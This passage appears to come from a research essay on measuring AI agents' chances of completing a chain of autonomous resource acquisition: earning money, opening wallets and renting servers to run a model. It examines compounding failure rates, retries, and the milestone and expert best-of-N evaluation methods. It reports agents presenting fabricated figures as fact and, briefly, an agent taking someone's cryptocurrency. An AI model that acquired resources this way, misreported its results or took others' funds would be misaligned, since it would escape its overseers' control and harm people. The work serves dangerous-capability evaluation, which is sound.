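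METR defines an agent's time horizon as the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If a person would need three hours to complete the seven links, a half-life of 12 hours would give the agent an 84% chance of completing them, and the ends of the interval would give 68% and 97%.

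A calculation based on the half-life deserves little weight even if the half-life is exact, because METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software, machine-learning and cybersecurity problems with automatic scoring. None of them requires the agent to deal with a client who doesn't reply or a bank that asks for a passport.

METR's current tasks also can't measure the newest models well, and METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with them. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

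### Where the data depart from it

A constant hazard implies that an agent's 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is about a third of its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's original data, the two were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper behind the data, reports that models' 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, consistently more than the roughly threefold gap that a constant hazard implies. Part of the difference may come from the curve that METR fits. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that the 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% longer, though with a lot of uncertainty.

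Humans depart further from a constant hazard rate. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so a constant rate would predict about 0.4% success on 12-hour tasks, which are eight half-lives long. They actually completed more than 20%.

Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data, with a parameter κ that lets the hazard change as a task goes on. A κ of 1 means the hazard is constant, and a lower value means it falls over the course of the task. The fitted κ was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for humans. This changed Ord's mind, and in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) he wrote that agents probably do better than his earlier model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

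Shorter tasks matter most for the chain because each link is a fairly short piece of work that needs a high success rate. With a 12-hour half-life, an agent with a constant hazard could do ten-minute tasks with 99% reliability. With the same half-life and κ at 0.6, it could reach that reliability only on tasks under 40 seconds. The data hardly distinguish between curves that disagree this much, with Hamilton's fitting better for seven models and METR's for seven. A time horizon is therefore a poor source of success rates for individual links.

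The time a task takes a person may also be an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI systems barely changes between tasks of 2 and 30 human minutes, and rises steadily outside that range. Opening a wallet or an account probably falls within it, so knowing that one link takes a person five minutes and another twenty doesn't help much in predicting which is riskier for an agent.

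Ord had raised a deeper problem with inferring a falling hazard from these curves in a footnote to his first paper. Suppose that an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and ten hours on the other half, with a constant hazard within each task. Its overall success rate would be 56% on two-hour tasks and 41% on four-hour tasks, whereas a single constant hazard across all tasks would give only 31% (56% squared) on the four-hour tasks. The hazard seems to fall because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easier kind.

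In SkillHorizon, Grok 4.6 completed 90.0% of the smallest tasks, then 81.4%, 74.8%, 60.5% and 52.4% as task size roughly doubled at each step. Squaring each figure to predict the next gives 81%, 66%, 56% and 37%. From the second doubling on, all five models beat the squared figure every time. No model completed any of the largest research or factory tasks, but three models completed over half of the largest social media and document tasks. This mixture of easy and hard settings could explain why the models beat the squared figures, even if no agent became less likely to fail as it worked.

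Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that curves like METR's are often compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises within each task, and that measuring the same curve more precisely cannot show which is true. Repeated runs of the same task can help, but only if the first part of a long task is as hard as the same work done as a separate short task.

Zhao tested this condition with a calculation in which each step uses the previous answer. The model Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task had 24 steps, and in 573 of 800 when the same steps began a 48-step task. Three further experiments, one with a model from another developer, gave the same kind of result. Most of Qwen3-8B's drop in accuracy came from the longer lists of numbers in its instructions, which added only 144 tokens.

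Separate tests can also mislead because a subtask can become harder merely by being part of a longer chain, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. This is a third reason, besides shared causes and bad handovers.

The hazard also tends to rise in experiments that follow a model through a single task. Sinha and colleagues asked models to keep a running total, giving them all the numbers and telling them which to add. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step, but its chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. The researchers then altered the record of earlier answers, and models made more mistakes when they could see more past ones. Models that reason before answering largely avoided this effect, so it is probably weaker in today's agents. But Zhao's models also reasoned before answering, and they still did worse on the longer tasks.

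Even when a constant failure rate per step fits an agent's results well, the rate may still rise during a run. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine mostly older models on four kinds of artificial task, and a constant rate gave the best fit in 28 of 36 cases. Yet accuracy at each step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. In a task that required following a hidden trail, Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87% of the time at eight steps. A constant failure rate would imply 76% at sixteen steps, but the model succeeded only 13% of the time.

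For a single chain, the evidence from within runs is more relevant than the curves across many tasks, because those curves average over easier and harder chains. This evidence suggests that later links may well be harder than they appear in separate tests, though most of it comes from arithmetic and other artificial problems. Zhao also found that the second half of the long calculation became about as easy as a short task when the model received the correct halfway answer and started afresh. Evaluators do much the same when they start an agent from a prepared state in the middle of a chain, so the success rates they measure from there could be too high.

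## Recovery from failure and the effect of repeated attempts

The formulas for compounding errors treat the first failure as the end of the run, but an agent whose payment fails may try again. To recover, an agent has to notice the failure, find its cause, choose another approach, and still have the time, money and access to try it. A separate subtask test gives some evidence about each of these, but it usually demands less of the agent than a full chain would.

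A test of opening an account shows whether the agent reacts to errors that appear during sign-up, but it ends before slower failures appear. A grader also catches mistakes the agent missed. In a full chain, there is no grader to catch them, so the agent continues without correcting them.

Finding the cause of a failure is easier in a separate test because the evaluators have checked everything the agent starts with, so the fault almost always lies within the step. In a chain, a failed payment could mean the wallet is empty, the agent saved the wrong key two days ago, the hosting company has frozen the account, or the payment service is down.

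Tests that prescribe one route reveal little about whether an agent can change its approach, since an agent that would have switched to a different hosting company cannot do so. Testing steps separately also gives each one a new budget, which hides whether the agent would have had enough left for another attempt. A test can also be stricter than real conditions, because it may stop after an hour when an agent outside the test could keep trying for weeks.

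### What extra tries are worth

Suppose an agent completes a step 70% of the time, notices every failure, and can try three times, with each try independent of the others. All three tries fail 0.3³ = 2.7% of the time, so the agent completes the step 97.3% of the time. A chain of seven such steps succeeds 0.973⁷ ≈ 83% of the time, compared with 0.7⁷ ≈ 8% for an agent with one try at each step.

The gain shrinks quickly if the agent misses some of its failures, because it moves on to the next link and never uses its remaining tries. If it notices each failure with probability d, its chance of completing a step with success rate p in three tries is

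p + p(1 − p)d + p(1 − p)²d²

Retries also help less if the agent keeps failing for the same reason. Suppose the agent fails a step on 30% of first tries, and half of those failures have a cause that recurs on every try, such as a website blocking the agent's browser. The agent then cannot complete the step in 15% of runs, however often it tries.

| Assumptions, for a step that succeeds 70% of the time on one try | Success at each link | Success on the full chain |
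|---|---|---|
| One try | 70% | 8% |
| Three tries, agent notices every failure | 97% | 83% |
| Three tries, agent notices 90% of failures | 94% | 65% |
| Three tries, agent notices 60% of failures | 85% | 32% |
| Three tries, agent notices every failure, half of first failures recur | 85% | 31% |
| Three tries, agent notices 60% of failures, half of first failures recur | 78% | 18% |

If the agent repeats the same mistakes, even unlimited retries would raise the chain's success rate only to 0.85⁷ ≈ 32%. The agent would have to change its approach to do better.

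This calculation works only if 70% is the success rate of a single try, which subtask scores rarely measure. In most tests, the agent can retry until the run ends, so the score already includes some recovery. Applying the formula to such a score means assuming that the agent would get three times the test's budget, and that problems it couldn't fix in one run would often disappear in the next. Failures that remain at the end of a run are probably more likely to recur than the average failure.

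### Whether agents notice

The two detection rates in the table are close to rates measured in an experiment. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, gave six models 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel and managing files, and made one tool call go wrong partway through. When the tool returned an explicit error, such as a timeout, agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials. When it returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number altered by 20 to 60 percent, they did so in 58.8%. Agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had worked properly, so some of the 58.8% may be false alarms that coincided with a fault.

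Telling two of the models to check each result made no measurable difference. Models that reason at length before acting noticed fewer faults than their ordinary counterparts, but changed their next action more often and recovered about as often.

Agents reached the expected final state in 55.6% of the trials where they noticed the fault and 55.7% of those where they didn't, partly because the faults they missed most often were also fairly harmless. Each fault occurred once, later calls worked normally, and a corrupted value changed what the agent read without changing the underlying records. Among trials with the same kind of fault, Kraishan found that agents that noticed it recovered more often, although part of this difference came from which models noticed more. In a resource-acquisition chain, an unnoticed error such as a wrong email address would persist, so noticing it should matter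 more. The trials also ended after 15 tool calls, a limit that 27% of them reached, and agents might have recovered more often with more calls.

Incomplete data is especially likely to mislead agents. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) ran four agents on 30 tasks with files, databases and a local web server, and introduced faults in 2,100 runs. The weakest agent reached the correct result in 19% of these runs and the best in 68%. When a tool returned only part of the data, 38% of runs ended with a wrong or unsupported answer that the agent presented as fact. When the system denied access, 15% of runs ended this way, and the agent usually reported that it could not do the task. One agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue of $32,000, but the true figure was $48,750.

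The agents usually accepted bad data. In 91% of the runs in which a tool returned partial or garbled data, they repeated the call at most once. An agent that received only half of its payment history might wrongly conclude that it could not afford a server and spend days looking for work it didn't need.

Software around the model can catch some of these errors. Kaynar and colleagues added a stronger model that watched the run, and code that compared the final answer with the data the tools had returned. Correct results rose from 45.6% to 56.3% of runs, and wrong answers presented as fact fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. Someone who wanted an agent to acquire resources could add such checks.

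### Finding the cause and choosing a response

An agent that notices a failure can still waste its remaining attempts if it misjudges the cause. Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Function Calling*, built 1,106 tasks with faulty tools, each with at least one way around the fault. The best of twelve models completed 51% of them. After the first failed call, models tried the same tool again in 44% to 76% of runs, but a model's retry rate was a poor predictor of its overall success.

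To test whether the models failed because they ran out of time or because they didn't understand the problem, the researchers took 200 of the tasks and gave five models another chance after they failed. Ten extra rounds of interaction raised the success rate by 3.5 to 11.5 percentage points, while a short explanation of what was wrong with the tools raised it by 25.5 to 35.5 points.

If retries had been independent, an agent that succeeds 45% of the time would have gained about 25 percentage points from one complete retry. The much smaller gain from ten extra rounds suggests that agents mostly repeated their mistakes. Newer models can probably diagnose more faults for themselves, but this result is still a good reason to distrust estimates that treat retries as independent.

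An agent should usually repeat a call after a dropped connection, change it if the error names a wrong value, and stop if it lacks permission. In *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), Woo, Conde and Reviriego tested how 13 open models respond to these three kinds of error. In one comparison, five of six models repeated the call after a temporary error in at most 37% of cases, and one of them never did. These fairly small models retried too rarely, whereas many of the agents in the previous study kept retrying without success.

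The position of the error message in the conversation also changed what the models did. Woo and colleagues wrote software that repeats the error in a new message and adds one sentence of advice, such as saying that a retry should work. The software raised success on explicit errors in one benchmark by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion, but produced no measurable gain on Kraishan's tasks.

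Even a sensible retry can do harm, because an action that timed out may still have succeeded. An agent that pays for a server, receives no confirmation and pays again may have bought two servers. It should check its balance or its list of servers before paying again, but a subtask test may not provide the access it needs to do so.

### What a failure destroys

The value of further tries also depends on how much earlier work a failure erases. Under full reset, any failure sends the agent back to the start of the chain. With retained progress, a failure costs only the attempt. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, give approximate chances of completing a chain of k steps within B attempts, when each attempt at a step succeeds with a small probability p:

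Full reset: B × p^k

Retained progress: (B × p)^k / k!

Let B be the number of attempts at single steps, so a run that fails at the third step uses three. Under full reset, the agent needs k successes in a row. Such a streak could begin at about B points, and the probability of completing it from any given point is p^k. With retained progress, the k successes can fall anywhere among the B attempts, and there are about B^k/k! ways to place them. Both approximations require B to be large and p to be small. The one for full reset also requires B × p^k to be small, and the one for retained progress requires B × p to be small.

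If an agent has 100 attempts to complete three hard steps, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success per attempt, B × p is 0.1, which is within range. Under full reset, the chance of finishing is 100 × 0.001³, or one in ten million. With retained progress, it is 0.1³/6, or about one in 6,000 (the exact figure is nearer one in 6,700). Doubling the budget doubles the chance under full reset but multiplies it by roughly eight with retained progress. A developer who assumed full reset could therefore badly underestimate what a persistent agent might achieve. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use this difference to work out how many attempts a record of failed tests can cover.

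The approximations don't work for an agent that completes each of seven links 70% of the time, but one can calculate its results directly. To finish the chain, it would need an average of 10 attempts at individual links with retained progress and 37 under full reset. Saving its progress once, after the fourth link, would reduce the 37 to 17. A file containing the right passwords and keys could provide such a saving point.

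Real failures in the chain don't fit either extreme. Some cost only a few minutes, while others destroy something that the agent cannot replace.

| Link | Failure the agent can usually try again | Failure it may be unable to undo |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Account | A form rejects an entry | The site bans the agent's address or network |
| 2. Money | A client turns down an offer | A freelance site closes the account and keeps the earnings |
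| 3. Wallet | The wallet software fails to install | The agent loses the only key to a funded wallet |
| 4. Identity | An uploaded image is unreadable | The company suspects fraud and closes the account |
| 5. Server | The chosen GPU is out of stock | The agent spends all its money on an unsuitable server |
| 6. Model | The installation crashes | Little, apart from the paid server time |
| 7. Bill | A payment is late but within a grace period | The company deletes the server and the only copy of the agent's files |

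Installing a model is the clearest case of retained progress, because the agent still has the server after a crash. An agent that loses its wallet key has to earn money again, though it may keep its accounts. An agent that stored everything on one server could lose its progress on the whole chain by missing one bill.

Even a small share of permanent failures limits how much retries can help. Suppose each try at a link succeeds 70% of the time, fails harmlessly 27% of the time, and ends the run for good 3% of the time. With unlimited tries, the agent completes a link with probability 0.70/0.73 ≈ 96%, and all seven links about 75% of the time. Reckless retrying could raise the share of permanent failures, because websites often treat many failed sign-ups as evidence of abuse.

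### Failures with and without an error message

Recovery over longer runs is harder to study because evaluators have to let the effects of agents' mistakes persist. In *ASIWorld* (2026), Lin, Wang and colleagues placed 14 agents in an online survival game where they could gather food, make tools, fight and build houses. All the agents ran in Claude Code, each with a different model. They shared one world for seven hours, and at fixed intervals the researchers' software sent them a short prompt to continue.

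Most agents eventually recovered when the game showed them that something was wrong. Every agent that ran out of food later found and ate some, and every builder that chose an invalid site later found a valid one. All but one of the agents that lacked materials or lost a fight later made something or won a fight.

Some of these recoveries took many attempts. The agent using MiMo-V2.6-Pro was rejected 468 times for choosing an invalid building site and succeeded only seven times. In the game, a rejection just delayed the agent. A hosting company would probably block an account long before 468 failed requests, so this agent's eventual success is weak evidence of how it would do at the links where failures can be permanent.

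Agents did worse when nothing prompted them. Five agents built all 37 pieces of a house, but only three fitted a lock to the door. The lock needed two pieces of wood and one of stone, and the game's guide described it on the same page as the house. The agents using Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra moved on to other activities once the counter reached 37 out of 37. Twelve of the 14 agents also filled at most two of their five equipment slots, and some entered dungeons without full armour.

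Lin and colleagues suggest that agents lose track of details that no counter or error message brings back to their attention. Some agents may instead have chosen to skip the lock, since they were told only to read the guide and play. The study also covers a single run, and an agent that spent hours building had less time to fight. The finding is still relevant to resource acquisition, because failing to back up a wallet key or arrange a server's renewal also causes no error at the time.

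In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang and colleagues sorted failures into seven categories. The examples in the last column apply their categories to the resource-acquisition chain.

| Category | What goes wrong | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | The surroundings change, or the agent misreads their state | A sign-up page fails to load and the agent thinks it has registered |
| Instruction | The task is unclear, or the agent misses part of it | The agent rents a server without the GPU it was told to get |
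| Planning | The agent chooses wrong steps or a wrong order | It rents the server before it has any income |
| False assumption | It treats a guess as a fact | It assumes that a host accepts Bitcoin |
| Catastrophic forgetting | It stops applying something it knew earlier | It exceeds a spending limit set on the first day |
| Memory limitation | Information drops out of the text it can see | It loses the name of the file that holds its key |
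| History error accumulation | Later steps build on an uncorrected mistake | It gives every client a mistyped wallet address |

GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 failed in 1,995 of the 3,132 runs. In web tasks, 74.9% of failures were planning errors and 11.3% were environment failures. Command-line failures were more varied, with 36.7% in planning, 25.9% in following instructions, 17.3% in dealing with the environment and 15.1% in memory. The types of failure also differed by model. Memory limitations caused 18.3% of GPT-5 mini's failures but 2.2% of Claude Sonnet 4's, while environment failures made up 32.5% of Claude's.

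Planning errors and forgotten instructions often produce no error message, so these shares suggest that many failures on long tasks are hard for the agent to notice. In one web task, an agent found the order total it had been asked for but left the page without reporting it. It repeated this until it reached the 60-step limit, and no page displayed an error.

The categories are less useful for measuring how often errors spread. "History error accumulation" accounts for only 0.1% of command-line failures and none elsewhere, probably because almost any accumulated error begins as a bad plan or a misread page and can be classified as that instead. A language model assigned the labels and agreed well with a human on 40 failed runs, but two human experts agreed with each other less closely. Both tested models are well behind today's best, so each category's share of failures may have changed considerably.

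In the same study's robot-arm tasks, the agent could not recover from mistakes because it had to write its whole plan before the arms moved. The GPT-5 agent's success rate fell from 93% at the shortest of four task lengths to 41%, 26% and 7% as the tasks got longer. In command-line and database tasks, where the agent could see results and correct its work, success stayed high for longer before it dropped. This is consistent with recovery helping, although the kinds of task differ in many other ways.

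### Whether the product of step rates is too low or too high

Multiplying the success rates of individual steps is most likely to underestimate agents when failures are easy to notice and recover from. An agent with weeks to spare can retry a crashed installation many times, and the ASIWorld results suggest that recent agents usually get past such obstacles.

On the other hand, separate tests could overstate how well an agent would do on the full chain, because they count some handover errors as successes. For example, an agent might pass a test of setting up a wallet without saving the key it needs for later steps. Being able to retry may not make up for such errors, as the shortfall in the Apple robot's simulated chains suggests.

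In resource acquisition, an agent's ability to recover from failure probably varies by link, and the links where recovery is hardest limit the gain from all the others. Suppose retries raise the success rate for opening an account, earning money, renting a server and installing a model from 70% to 97.3%, but the wallet, the identity check and the bill stay at 70%. The full chain then succeeds 0.973⁴ × 0.7³ ≈ 31% of the time. That is almost four times the 8% expected without retries, but far below the 83% that three independent tries at every link would give. Unnoticed handover errors would lower the rate further. If they spoiled three-quarters of the otherwise successful runs, it would fall back to about 8%.

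## Estimating full-chain success from prepared milestones

An agent that completes the whole chain once in 400 attempts on average would fail nearly every test, but it could still matter, because someone could start 400 copies of it. Evaluators would struggle to measure such a low rate with end-to-end runs. Even in 400 runs, they would have a 37% chance of seeing no success. In only 100 runs, that chance would be 78%, and a single success would suggest a rate of 1%, four times too high. Reducing the typical error to 30% of the true rate would take about 4,400 runs.

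In a 2024 paper on dangerous capabilities, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a less resource-intensive approach with a series of fallbacks. Evaluators start with full runs. If none succeeds, they run the agent from several points along the chain and combine the results, which is the milestone method. If the agent cannot get past a milestone, a human expert picks promising actions for it, and the evaluators convert the amount of help into a probability. If that fails too, they calculate how likely the model was to write out a human's solution word for word. This last estimate may be orders of magnitude too low because it counts only one of many possible routes.

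### How the milestone method works

1. The evaluators divide the task into milestones and decide how to check each one.
2. They run the agent from the beginning many times, and stop each run when it passes or fails the first milestone. The share of runs that pass is the estimate for that milestone.
3. For each later milestone, they put the agent in a prepared state, as if it had just passed the previous one, and again record the share of runs that pass.
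4. They multiply the shares.

For n milestones, M₁ to Mₙ, the estimate is

P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁)

The method uses the product rule, but each factor depends only on the milestone just before it. This simplification is good enough if the prepared state contains everything relevant that the earlier work would have left behind. The method also assumes that the agent can complete the task only by passing every milestone in the listed order.

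To estimate the uncertainty, evaluators first treat every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely for each milestone. They update this assumption with the passes and failures they observe, then multiply the resulting distributions to get one for the full-chain success rate. That rate has a 2.5% chance of exceeding the 97.5% upper bound.

*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) proves that when the assumption holds, the milestone estimate never has a higher variance than an estimate from the same number of full runs. For example, an agent that passes each of two milestones one time in 20 completes the whole task one time in 400. In 100 full runs, about 95 fail at the first milestone and provide no information about the second, whereas the milestone method tests each milestone 100 times. The researchers simulated both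 experiments ten million times and found that the variance of the milestone estimate was 9.5 times lower. Its typical error was 0.16 percentage points, compared with 0.50 for full runs, when the true rate was 0.25%.

The researchers assumed the two experiments took roughly equal effort, because each milestone is only part of the task. This assumption slightly favors the milestone method. If evaluators stopped every full run at its first failure, 100 full runs would require only about 105 milestone attempts, compared with 200 for the milestone method. For the same effort, the milestone method's variance would then be about five times lower than that of full runs.

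Each additional milestone reduces the error by less than the one before. The table shows the typical error for a task with a true success rate of 1 in 400, if all its milestones are equally hard and each gets 100 trials.

| Milestones | Success at each | Typical error, as a share of the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (full runs) | 0.25% | 200% |
| 2 | 5% | 65% |
| 4 | 22% | 38% |
| 8 | 47% | 30% |
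| 16 | 69% | 27% |

Each added milestone also fixes more of the route the agent must take, so there is little reason to use more than about eight.

### How the estimates compared with full runs

Højmark and colleagues also tested the method on agents, using ten short tasks that involved running commands, writing Python and solving logic or maths problems. They chose tasks in which each step needs the result of the one before, which should suit the method. GPT-4o attempted six tasks and the older GPT-3.5 attempted four. They ran each full task 100 times and tested each milestone 100 times.

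The researchers then graded the full runs in two ways. Under strict grading, a run succeeded only if the agent submitted the right answer at every milestone, in order. The other method counted only the final answer.

| Task | Milestones | Milestone estimate | 97.5% upper bound | Full runs, every milestone required | Full runs, final answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent script | 2 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |
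| Debugging program | 2 | 36% | 45% | 30% | 40% |
| Marathon pace | 2 | 18% | 23% | 20% | 25% |
| Collatz sequence | 3 | 67% | 75% | 72% | 76% |
| Secret Santa | 3 | 32% | 40% | 38% | 48% |
| Scavenger hunt | 5 | 39% | 48% | 46% | 79% |
| Food sales | 2 | 77% | 84% | 73% | 95% |
| Fibonacci square | 3 | 25% | 33% | 27% | 29% |
| Freon volume | 2 | 56% | 65% | 58% | 91% |
| Double then double | 8 | 95% | 97% | 96% | 96% |

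When every milestone was required, the estimates fitted well, and the true success rate fell outside the 97.5% interval only for the agent script task. When only the final answer counted, the true rate was above the interval in seven of the ten tasks.

Some of the seven misses are more convincing than others. The "true" rates also come from 100 runs, so a rate near 50% could be off by about ten points either way. The misses on the Collatz and marathon tasks were only one or two points, which could easily be chance. But chance can't plausibly explain the gaps for the scavenger hunt and the freon task, where the agent's success rate was far above the upper bound.

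The experiment also provides little evidence about rare success, which is what the method is for. Under strict grading, nine of the ten tasks had success rates of at least 20%, and the one rare task was the one that didn't fit. This problem is hard to avoid. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, propose comparing a prediction from separate stages with the observed rate of full runs by taking the logarithm of their ratio. If a share q of m trials passes at each stage, and a share P of m₀ full runs succeeds, the variance of this logarithm is approximately

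Σ (1 − q) / (m q) + (1 − P) / (m₀ P)

where the sum runs over the stages. With 100 full runs, the last term is 0.01 if the agent succeeds half the time, but about 4 if it succeeds once in 400. Evaluators can therefore check the method cheaply only on tasks that are easy enough to measure without it.

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with current agents. They would probably pass most of these ten tasks nearly every time, so a useful repeat would need harder ones.

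### Why the method missed successful runs

The runs that passed strict grading are a subset of those that reached the right final answer. In the scavenger hunt, for example, 46 of the 79 successful runs also passed every milestone in order. The milestone method estimates only how often the agent succeeds by the prescribed route, so its estimate should be close to the true success rate multiplied by the share of successes that take that route. If half of an agent's successes take another route, the estimate will be about half the true rate, and running more trials won't correct it.

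An agent can leave the prescribed route by doing the steps in a different order. In a DeepMind task that involved building a software product, installing the web framework Flask came after signing up for an outside service, but an agent could install Flask first. Some steps in the seven-link chain can also be reordered.

An agent can also skip a step. One of Højmark and colleagues' tasks included a question with 12 possible answers, so an agent that had got every earlier step wrong could still guess correctly one time in 12. In the seven-link chain, an agent can sometimes skip the identity check.

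Sometimes the agent finds a route nobody expected. The researchers assumed a model would solve one problem in kilometres per hour, but it used marathons per hour. The OpenAI agent that took someone else's cryptocurrency is a more worrying example.

Finally, the agent may make progress that the grader doesn't recognise. Some agents solved a step but forgot to submit the answer or submitted it in the wrong format. Others correctly guessed the output of a long program without running it. Evaluators can fix much of this by checking the state of the world, such as whether a wallet contains money, instead of asking the agent to report each step. This also avoids hinting at which steps to take. Højmark and colleagues told agents to submit their intermediate answers in both kinds of run, so the hints can't explain the difference between the two.

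### Tasks with one route and tasks with many

Another of DeepMind's tasks, setting up a Bitcoin wallet, suits the method well. Its milestones are downloading the software, creating a wallet and generating an address, and the researchers found it hard to imagine another order or another way of doing it. But a capable agent could instead write a short program that produces a key and the matching address, without downloading any wallet software. Evaluators could allow for this by using a single milestone, an address whose key the agent holds.

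The Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs in a fixed sequence, is an extreme example of a suitable task. Before attempting a version with a million steps, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) estimated the success rate per step by running its system on a random sample of steps. The error rate per step stayed very stable as the number of disks increased. Every position in this puzzle has a complete and simple description, so a prepared state leaves nothing out.

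An open-ended product is at the other extreme. An agent asked to build a website for playing hex chess can choose among many programming tools and can write the rules or the graphics first. If a later milestone starts from a human's half-finished site, the test covers only the ways of finishing that site. DeepMind's researchers had trouble defining milestones for a task about a computer worm that queries a language model, because the right steps depended on how that model behaved.

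Some tasks in the resource-acquisition chain, such as setting up a wallet and installing a model, are fairly fixed, but an agent could get money by freelancing, selling a product, or persuading someone to send it. A test that prescribes freelancing could estimate the agent's success at freelancing well but miss most of its overall chance of getting money. Evaluators could instead treat "has $100 to spend" as one milestone and let the agent choose how to reach it, but they would then need to run enough full attempts at that step to see some successes.

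### Human-written and self-generated starting points

DeepMind's evaluators started later milestones from a human-written solution to the earlier ones, but Højmark and colleagues mostly used the agent's own work. When a run passed a milestone, their software saved the full text of the run and the number of messages the agent had left. Each trial of the next milestone started from a randomly chosen saved run. The agent therefore inherited its earlier choices and had 30 messages for the whole task, as in a full run. The researchers used a human-written start only when the agent never passed the earlier milestone.

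The choice of starting solution can greatly change the estimate. In the agent script task, GPT-3.5 had to modify a program, run it, and modify it again based on the output. It passed the first milestone in seven of 100 trials, each time with a poor solution. When the researchers started the second milestone from these solutions, they estimated a 0.1% success rate for the whole task, compared with 1% in full runs. When they started it from a human-written solution instead, the estimate rose to 4.3%. This implies that the agent passed the second milestone more than half the time when continuing from human work, but only about 1% of the time when continuing from its own.

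The observed full-chain success rate of 1% comes from a single success in 100 runs, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.03% to 5.4%. The estimate from the human-written start is four times the observed rate and the estimate from the agent's own work is a tenth of it, but both fall within that range, so either could be right. The 100 trials of the second milestone also used only seven different starting points. If those seven were unusually bad, repeating the trials would not reveal it, and the interval calculated from them would be much too narrow.

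Studies of newer coding agents provide better evidence. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 100 chains of about three related software bugs each. On average, agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started each one from code in which humans had correctly fixed the earlier bugs, and 36.5% when they started from the code left by their own earlier attempts.

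This large gap overstates the problem for the milestone method. The agent continued to the next bug even if it had failed to fix the previous one, so many of its starting points were already broken. The milestone method uses only states in which the agent has passed the earlier steps. The share of chains with every bug fixed is a fairer comparison. It was 20.0% with human starts and 17.0% with the agent's own work, so human-written starts made the estimate about 18% too high. Some combinations of model and settings did better when continuing from the agent's own work than from human starts, which Jin and colleagues attribute to useful context from a correct earlier fix. The researchers had also selected chains on which another model did well from human starts, which may have widened the gap slightly.

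The same caution applies to *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which reports results for longer software projects. Agents scored above 80% when they attempted milestones separately, and at most 38.03% when they built on their own work. These scores give credit for partly finished milestones and include work done after earlier failures, so they don't show how far an estimate made by multiplying milestone success rates would be from the actual full-chain success rate.

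Jin and colleagues give examples of how an agent can complete a step yet leave a bad starting point for the next one. In one chain, the agent rewrote three files unrelated to the bug. A later bug involved two of those files, and all eight of its tests failed. In another chain, the agent changed only the two files that the bug report mentioned, while the human fix had changed five. As a result, a later fix failed even though the agent had edited the right file correctly.

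Some evaluators use human-written starts to exclude such errors. *EvoArena* (2026), a benchmark that includes chains of software updates, applies the reference solution after each step so that an agent's earlier failures don't affect its later results. This is reasonable when measuring skill at a particular step, but a full-chain estimate needs to include the effects of earlier failures.

A human-written start may also be incompatible with the agent's own valid solution to the previous stage, as Peng and colleagues point out. For example, an agent might set up a wallet for one cryptocurrency, then start the next milestone with an account at a host that accepts only another. Each result would be valid separately, but their product wouldn't describe any run that could happen. The researchers recommend that evaluators state in advance what each starting point contains, how much of the earlier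 history the agent can see, what the instructions reveal and how large the agent's budget is, since changing any of these can change the estimate.

Self-generated starts avoid this mismatch, but evaluators have to be able to save and copy them. Good tools exist for doing this inside a sealed container. *SPROUT* (2026), a system for training coding agents, saves the files and the matching conversation after every tool call, so researchers can restart a run from any of these points. Copying a run is much harder once the agent acts outside the container. If an agent has earned $50, evaluators can copy its wallet file 100 times, but all the copies would share the same $50, and the first to rent a server might spend it. A hosting company would also notice 100 agents using one account.

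Trying both kinds of start is sensible when both are possible. A large difference between the estimates would show that the quality of the agent's handovers matters. Estimates that agree closely could still be wrong for real use, because the states an agent reaches over weeks of real use may be easier or harder than any in the test. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use the term "transport assumption" for the claim that results from prepared states carry over to real use, and note that tests from such states do not check it.

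### Expert best-of-N

If the agent never passes a milestone, its estimated success rate there is zero or depends mostly on the evaluators' starting assumptions. DeepMind's next fallback, expert best-of-N, is to help the agent and measure how much help it needs. Each time the agent has to act, the software samples N possible actions from the model and lists them from most to least probable. An expert goes down the list and chooses the first action that seems likely to make progress. If it is in position i, the expert's help costs log₂(i(i + 1)) bits, where each bit halves the estimated probability of success. For a run with k steps, the estimate is

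P(task) ≈ 1/(i₁(i₁ + 1)) × 1/(i₂(i₂ + 1)) × … × 1/(iₖ(iₖ + 1))

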